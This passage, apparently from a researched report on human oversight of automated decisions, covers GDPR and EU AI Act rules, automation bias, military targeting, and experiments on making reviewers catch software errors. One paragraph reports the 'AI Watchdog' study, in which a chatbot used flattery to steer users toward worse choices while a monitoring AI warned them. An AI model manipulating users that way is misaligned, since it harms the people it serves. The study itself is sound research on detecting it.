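But if a person really did take part in a decision, the people it affects can lose one of their GDPR rights to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, criticises the appeal court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions. If a human dismissed a driver after a thorough review, the driver could not use the right to find out how the algorithm worked, even if the algorithm had supplied most of the case for dismissal. The Austrian regulator had read the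 same provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading.

### Ten seconds and full power

A hypothetical recruiter handles job applications for a company with offices in Dublin, London and Los Angeles. Software scores each applicant and proposes an interview or a rejection. She has ten years' experience, understands how the software works and can reverse any proposal with one click, and nobody discourages her from doing so. She has ten seconds per application, so she gets through 2,160 in six hours.

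She has enough knowledge and power to satisfy all three tests, but probably does not analyse most of the applications. At 240 words a minute, she can read 40 words in ten seconds, while a 600-word CV would take her two and a half minutes.

In Dublin, most of her reviews would probably fail because she cannot consider all the relevant data. But ten seconds is not automatically too short. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers a review less meaningful the less time the reviewer has, but says there is no ideal amount of time. If a nursing job legally requires a licence and the applicant has none, ten seconds may be enough.

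The London reviews would probably fail too, and the company's use of a score to predict each applicant's performance would count against it. The Act is too new to be sure how much profiling will matter. But the company could keep rejecting people this way if it provided the safeguards.

The Los Angeles reviews have the clearest problem, because the recruiter must analyse other relevant information as well as the score. The company might argue that nothing else is relevant because the score already summarises the CV. A regulator would have good reason to reject this, since accepting it would mean treating any software output as proof of its own accuracy.

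Her average time could also combine two very different kinds of review. She might spend two seconds on each of 2,000 applications and 110 seconds on each of the other 160, for the same total of six hours. The 160 might then count as human decisions and the 2,000 as automated ones. The Amsterdam court separated the drivers' cases in the same way, so the company would need records of individual reviews, not just an average.

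Giving her three minutes for every CV would probably satisfy all three tests, but it would not ensure that she caught many mistakes. She might read each CV carefully and still be swayed by the score. Under these laws, a review can count as meaningful if a person took a real part in the decision, even if the review was ineffective.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring effective review. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many uses in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing count as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it.

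Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). It names no others, and its legislative history does not explain why it names only this one.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to find a person in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But both can rely on the same evidence. In Robert Williams's case, the detective and the witness could both have confirmed the match from the same poor video. Where EU or national lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely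 users of this technology.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR still applies to the recruiter's company.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty about awareness would be easy to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might just add a notice that people tend to trust computers too much. The students in the flight simulator received such a warning and still followed most of the wrong prompts. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that courts should ask whether a provider's measures work, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

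Automation bias would be difficult to prove in court. A single wrong approval does not show it, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. A court would need evidence from many decisions, or from an experiment that recreated the reviewer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewer had been told and check time stamps for lapses of attention.

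Telling whether a reviewer deferred to the software also requires knowing what the right decision was. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider considers its system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. A reviewer who accepts the result may be deferring to the software, or she may have decided that a difference of one person proves little. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would show whether she was right.

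Their other main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party. Automation bias depends on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but also on the workload, which the employer sets. A provider could make the recruiter record her own view before she sees the score, but it could not stop her employer from giving her 2,160 applications a day.

Article 26 of the Act requires employers and other *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes making reviewers aware of automation bias. A court might also decide that "support" includes enough time for review, but the Act sets no minimum.

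A strict duty to prevent automation bias could lead reviewers to reject good recommendations. A provider worried about fines might design its system to make reviewers doubt them. The wrong rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected, while the provider could cite a high override rate as evidence of independent review.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control every action by hand. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

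The directive does not set a minimum time for review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to software like Maven when the software only proposes targets for people to approve. The goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour was therefore compatible with the directive's wording.

The presidents of the United States and China discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*), but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). President Trump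 spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

"Control" sounds more demanding than "involved", but neither government said how long a person must spend on a decision, what they must examine or how anyone would verify this. An officer who approved a name after checking only that it belonged to a man would still count as involved.

A fixed minimum review time would not suit every weapon, since a Patriot crew may have only a minute to stop a real missile. A military could instead set a minimum standard of evidence for each kind of decision, such as requiring a recent independent source for any target chosen in advance. That requirement could have exposed the outdated entry for the Minab school.

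### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, thinks that many laws requiring human oversight do more to protect algorithms than people. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which appeared in a law journal in 2022, Green surveyed 41 such policies. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
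2. This condition protects the public only if those people can recognise and correct the algorithms' mistakes.
3. Research suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably, even with explanations, training or more discretion.
4. The condition still makes the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they could not otherwise justify and shift responsibility to front-line staff.
5. Agencies should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review and reject their case before they adopt it.

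Oversight arguably protects people in ways other than correcting mistakes. A reviewer can listen to someone, explain a decision and consider circumstances that no form covers. People may have a right to this even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. But a reviewer who never contacts the person affected, as happened in three of the Uber drivers' cases, provides none of these benefits.

The evidence about correcting mistakes is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. The Allegheny call workers noticed many scores that were too low, and officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Unreliable oversight can also be worth having. Reviewers who stop only 30% of wrong decisions may prevent a great deal of harm if they rarely overturn correct ones. Green could answer that an agency with an oversight rule seldom knows what share of wrong decisions its reviewers stop.

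Green's claim that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable is the hardest part of the account to test. Cigna and the Department of Veterans Affairs both answered criticism by pointing to the people who made the final decisions, which fits the claim but does not show that either would have given up its software without them. Some organisations would remove the human reviewers, as Uber did when it let software block drivers automatically.

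Green's remedy could fail in the same way as the reviews it is meant to replace, because officials might approve long technical assessments without reading them. Few members of the public would read them either. An agency would also have to repeat any experiment it ran before launch, since reviewers who were alert then might become complacent after two years of good recommendations.

The case for testing oversight still holds against most of these objections. It holds even if human review sometimes works, as long as the quality of review varies widely and a rule requiring it does not show how good it is. An agency could keep its reviewers if it could show that they catch enough mistakes.

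### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about shifting responsibility builds on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

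One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots' mistakes. Elish points to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency, much as Bainbridge had warned.

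The case of Uber's self-driving cars is less clear-cut. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone instead of the road. US accident investigators named this distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

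Vasquez, the safety driver, had some control because Vasquez could have watched the road. But Uber made a lapse of attention more likely by choosing to have one person monitor a car that usually drove itself. Blaming only Vasquez leaves out the part of the accident that Uber could most easily have prevented.

Laws that require a human reviewer can create the same problem. If the recruiter wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the record will show that she made the decision and had full power to decide otherwise. But she could not have read all 2,160 proposals, so her power to reverse any one of them makes her control over the day's results look greater than it was.

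Reviewers should keep some personal responsibility, since people who have to account for their accuracy sometimes check more carefully. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that holding reviewers accountable for wrong decisions can discourage them from overruling the algorithm. An employer could hold the recruiter responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake in a CV she had time to read, and take responsibility itself for the length of her queue. The GDPR already places the main legal responsibility on the organisation, which is why the drivers sued Uber rather than its two reviewers in Kraków.

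## Methods for making reviewers check, and how well they work

An organisation can change what its reviewers see, when they see it and how many cases they get. A change that makes reviewers accept fewer wrong recommendations may still do harm, because they may also reject more correct ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, people who overrode the advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The experiment varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with a written explanation. People followed the advice more often in some conditions than in others, but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ.

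### Judging before seeing the advice

To reduce anchoring, software can make reviewers commit to an answer before it shows its own. The benefits officer would read the file, enter "stop" or "continue", and only then see the recommendation. Researchers call designs that interrupt quick agreement *cognitive forcing functions*.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table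 combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also followed good advice less often. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

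Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked them. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that the benefit was greatest among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The designs may therefore give the least help to the reviewers who need it most.

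Later results are mixed. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. In both tasks, people could check the whole answer on the screen.

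Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help doctors and final-year medical students in an experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, more than a third of them students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy on successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and zero. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

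That gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people and they varied widely, but the experiment gives no sign that judging first helped. The doctors' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they must have been abandoning correct ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI may conclude that her own judgement is getting worse.

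Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's advice also takes as long as deciding it without software, unless they enter a quick guess just to see the advice. A busy officer could type "continue" every time and then change the answer whenever the software disagreed. An agency can detect this by checking how accurate the first answers are. Recording first answers also lets the agency count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

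### Explanations

An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check, and the economic account of checking predicts that people will then check more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI proposed a route and explained it either with turn-by-turn directions or by highlighting the path. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that on hard mazes, highlighting reduced overreliance but complicated directions did not. On easy mazes, even a simple explanation made no difference, presumably because people could already check the route without it.

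Explanations of a language model's answers often discourage checking, because a wrong answer can come with a fluent argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

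For the benefits officer, a paragraph explaining why the payroll record "strongly matches" the claimant is probably worse than no explanation. Showing the two birth dates side by side would be more useful, but it would only help the officer check the claimant's identity, not whether the agency had sent notice.

Software can also report what it found without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk, their decisions stayed unbiased. However, people may also make less use of a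 good system's findings if it does not recommend an action.

### Warnings and training

Warnings about AI error are easy to give, but people who receive them may still not know which recommendations to doubt. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had students classify images of invented tissue by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the images. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong eventually made fewer errors on those samples than students told nothing about its accuracy. A third group, told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

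The students who weren't warned guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still followed much of its wrong advice. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had been warned still made more errors than people working without AI.

Some warnings have no visible effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Training has also had mixed results. It helped the students in the flight simulator, but the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still scored lower when there were planted errors.

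A warning may work better if it appears at the moment of decision. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery to steer them towards worse choices. A second AI monitored the conversation. When it warned people about a tactic as the chatbot used it, they followed 53.7% of the recommendations meant to steer them, down from 71.7%. Warnings given in advance had no statistically significant effect, and making people write a response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

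This kind of warning depends on a second system that can detect problems. The monitoring AI's output matched the planned script only about 80% of the time, so people who rely on its warnings can still make omission errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers may miss errors just because errors are rare. Airport security officers examine thousands of X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb. In laboratory searches, people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

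Each of these habits is reasonable for someone who has found nothing in the last 500 bags. But they can make a system's remaining errors harder to catch as it becomes more accurate. If a software update cuts the agency's error rate from 4% to 0.4%, and reviewers then catch 40% of the errors in the cases they check, down from 75%, fewer errors will get through overall, but the reviewers will contribute less to preventing them.

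The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at and splitting the image into two halves. They had more success by adding images that all contained a target and telling people afterwards where it was. In one of their experiments, this raised the share of rare targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without increasing false alarms.

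But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, people searched for both a letter T and a letter O. When every extra image contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the extra images drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the targets they had been seeing. An agency that plants only mistaken identities may therefore improve its officers' ability to spot wrong birth dates but not missing notice letters.

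### Planted errors at airports

Many airports already plant errors with a technique called threat image projection. The software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the officer presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the image again without it. The airport records how many planted threats each officer finds, and the EU requires extra training for those who score too low.

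In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. However, officers found 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their detection rate for planted threats.

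Suppose the benefits agency plants 50 wrong recommendations in its queue and its reviewers find 35. The estimated detection rate is 35/50, or 70%. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.065,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 57% to 83%. With 200 planted errors and 140 found, the range would narrow to 64% to 76%.

The agency can use this rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers found 28 real errors in the same period, the estimated total is 28/0.7 = 40, so they missed about 12. With a detection rate anywhere from 57% to 83%, they could have missed between 6 and 21. These estimates hold only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

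Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), officers rated about a third of 600 planted images as unrealistic. Some showed threats where no terrorist would put them, because they would be too easy to spot. Officers may also recognise images they have seen before. In an office, whoever writes the planted errors will probably choose mistakes people already know about, which reviewers are also most likely to look for.

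Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A supervisor who wants a demanding test may hide the mistake deep in a file, while many real mistakes are as obvious as a wrong birth date. The agency can reduce both problems by planting copies of real errors that came to light through appeals, though this leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

Fifty planted errors are too few to measure individual reviewers' performance well. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison of officers required about 100 per officer. The reliability they recommend when a score has consequences, such as compulsory training, required 214 on average. If the agency plants 50 a month among five reviewers, each gets ten a month, and a rough comparison takes ten months.

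Reviewers who reject everything will find every planted error, so the test also needs to measure false alarms, which the airport could not do reliably. The agency could plant recommendations it has already verified as correct and count how often reviewers reject them. It must withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approves, or the test will stop a real person's payment.

### Second reviewers

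A second reviewer helps most when neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Otherwise, each may rely on the other to check the file. Becker and colleagues note that studies have found conflicting evidence on whether a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a different arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides. The researchers tested this by recombining judgements that 1,229 people had already made on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, rather than by running the process live. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases,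 depending on the task.

If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, the accuracy is

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which one of them is wrong and the second person decides correctly between them. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone.

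But when the AI is wrong, both people have to be right, which happens only 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one person working alone. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness. When the AI was wrong, their arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. The arrangement made up for this loss because the AI was right 77% of the time.

This makes it good for reaching accurate answers but poor at catching the software's mistakes. For a harmful action such as stopping a payment, an agency could use a stricter rule and act only if an officer who has not seen the recommendation reaches the same conclusion. With *p* = 0.7, this rule would block 70% of the wrong stops, but also 30% of the right ones.

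### Minimum times and volume limits

A minimum review time removes the incentive to click quickly, but it cannot make anyone read, and the direct evidence for it is weak. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people still tended to miss rare targets when they had to wait before answering. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment did reduce reliance on wrong advice, but it came before the advice appeared, when people had nothing to do except think about the question. A delay after the advice appears is probably less useful.

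The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less.

A minimum review time also has to be feasible with the staff available. If the benefits agency required even ten minutes for each recommendation, it would need more than three times as many reviewers or a smaller caseload.

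If the agency went back to 90 recommendations a day, its reviewers could check every one properly. They would catch 2.7 errors a day, the same number as at 600 a day. But only 0.9 errors a day would get through instead of 21.3, because the agency would act on fewer recommendations.

With this limit, about 490 correct recommendations a day have to wait. Delays in stopping overpayments may cost the agency a lot of money. Delays in paying new claimants could leave families without income, and a manager facing a growing backlog will be tempted to raise the limit. A limit also fails if the agency lets software decide the remaining cases alone and reports only on the 90 that people reviewed.

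Limits on how long people work without a break address tiredness but don't shorten the queue. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position after about 20 minutes. A benefits office could rotate staff between reviewing recommendations and handling claims from scratch, which would also keep them in practice at deciding cases without software.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

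An agency can have reviewers check only the cases in which the software has low confidence. This works if low confidence is a good sign of error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model's answer was wrong on 76 of them (62%).

Showing people a model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. It may be best to hide the software's recommendation from reviewers in the cases it refers to them.

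Referral fails when the software gives a wrong match a high confidence score. The officer's payroll match scored 94%, so if the agency had referred only matches below 90%, nobody would have looked at the man with the same name. The agency needs to check some high-confidence matches at random to find out how often they are wrong.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on combining people with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well the two performed together.

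The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and the result may be more troubling for better ones, because a person's changes would lower accuracy on more tasks. Later experiments fit this pattern. Doctors using the AI that classified heart sounds were right only 81% of the time when it was 90% accurate. When its accuracy fell, they did better than the AI but worse than they had unaided.

A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the few mistakes that would do the most damage. Most experiments count every error equally, so they cannot show whether reviewers do this.

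### Replacing nominal review with audits and limits

If reviewers catch almost no errors, an organisation could drop the review and spend the money on testing the software, auditing samples of its decisions, limiting what it can do (as permission limits on AI agents already do) and making its actions reversible. The organisation would also have to stop claiming that a person checks each decision.

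Audits can reveal problems that individual reviewers struggle to notice. By the end, the AI was wrong every time, yet only six of the 48 doctors reported that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such failures because they can monitor results across many patients. For example, a hospital that established the right answer for 100 cases a week would see errors rise from about 10 to 40 if the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%.

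In the benefits agency, checking 90 random cases a day takes 30 hours and catches 2.7 of the 24 daily errors, or about one for every 11 hours of work. Suppose the agency replaced this review with an audit of 30 random decisions a day, which would take 10 hours. Over 20 working days, the auditors would examine 600 decisions and find 18 of the roughly 24 errors. If half came from confusing people with the same name, the agency could correct the matching rule and prevent about 12 errors a day. Fewer errors would remain than under the current review if the agency's corrections prevented more than 2.7 a day, or about 11% of the total.

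Audits help only if someone acts on the findings. In 2019 an analyst correctly noticed that the building in Minab had changed, but the target database stayed wrong. Audits also come after the decision, so they suit actions that an organisation can undo. The agency could delay each stop to payments by two weeks and restore payments quickly when a claimant objects, but repaying the rent later would not undo an eviction. Missile strikes and arrests have to be checked before they happen.

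The law may also require a person to decide, and a reviewer can notice a kind of mistake that no test was designed to find. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could not have relied on an audit a month later. An organisation could therefore keep careful review for severe or irreversible actions and drop it elsewhere, but it would first need to know which of its reviews are reviews in name only.

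Comparing outcomes with and without review is a slow way to find out how well reviewers catch errors. The agency's review lowers its error rate only from 4% to 3.55%. The agency would need to audit about 28,000 decisions made with review and as many made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Planting 50 errors at random in the queue would be far quicker. Reviewers who properly check 15% of cases and catch 75% of the errors in them would find about six of the 50.
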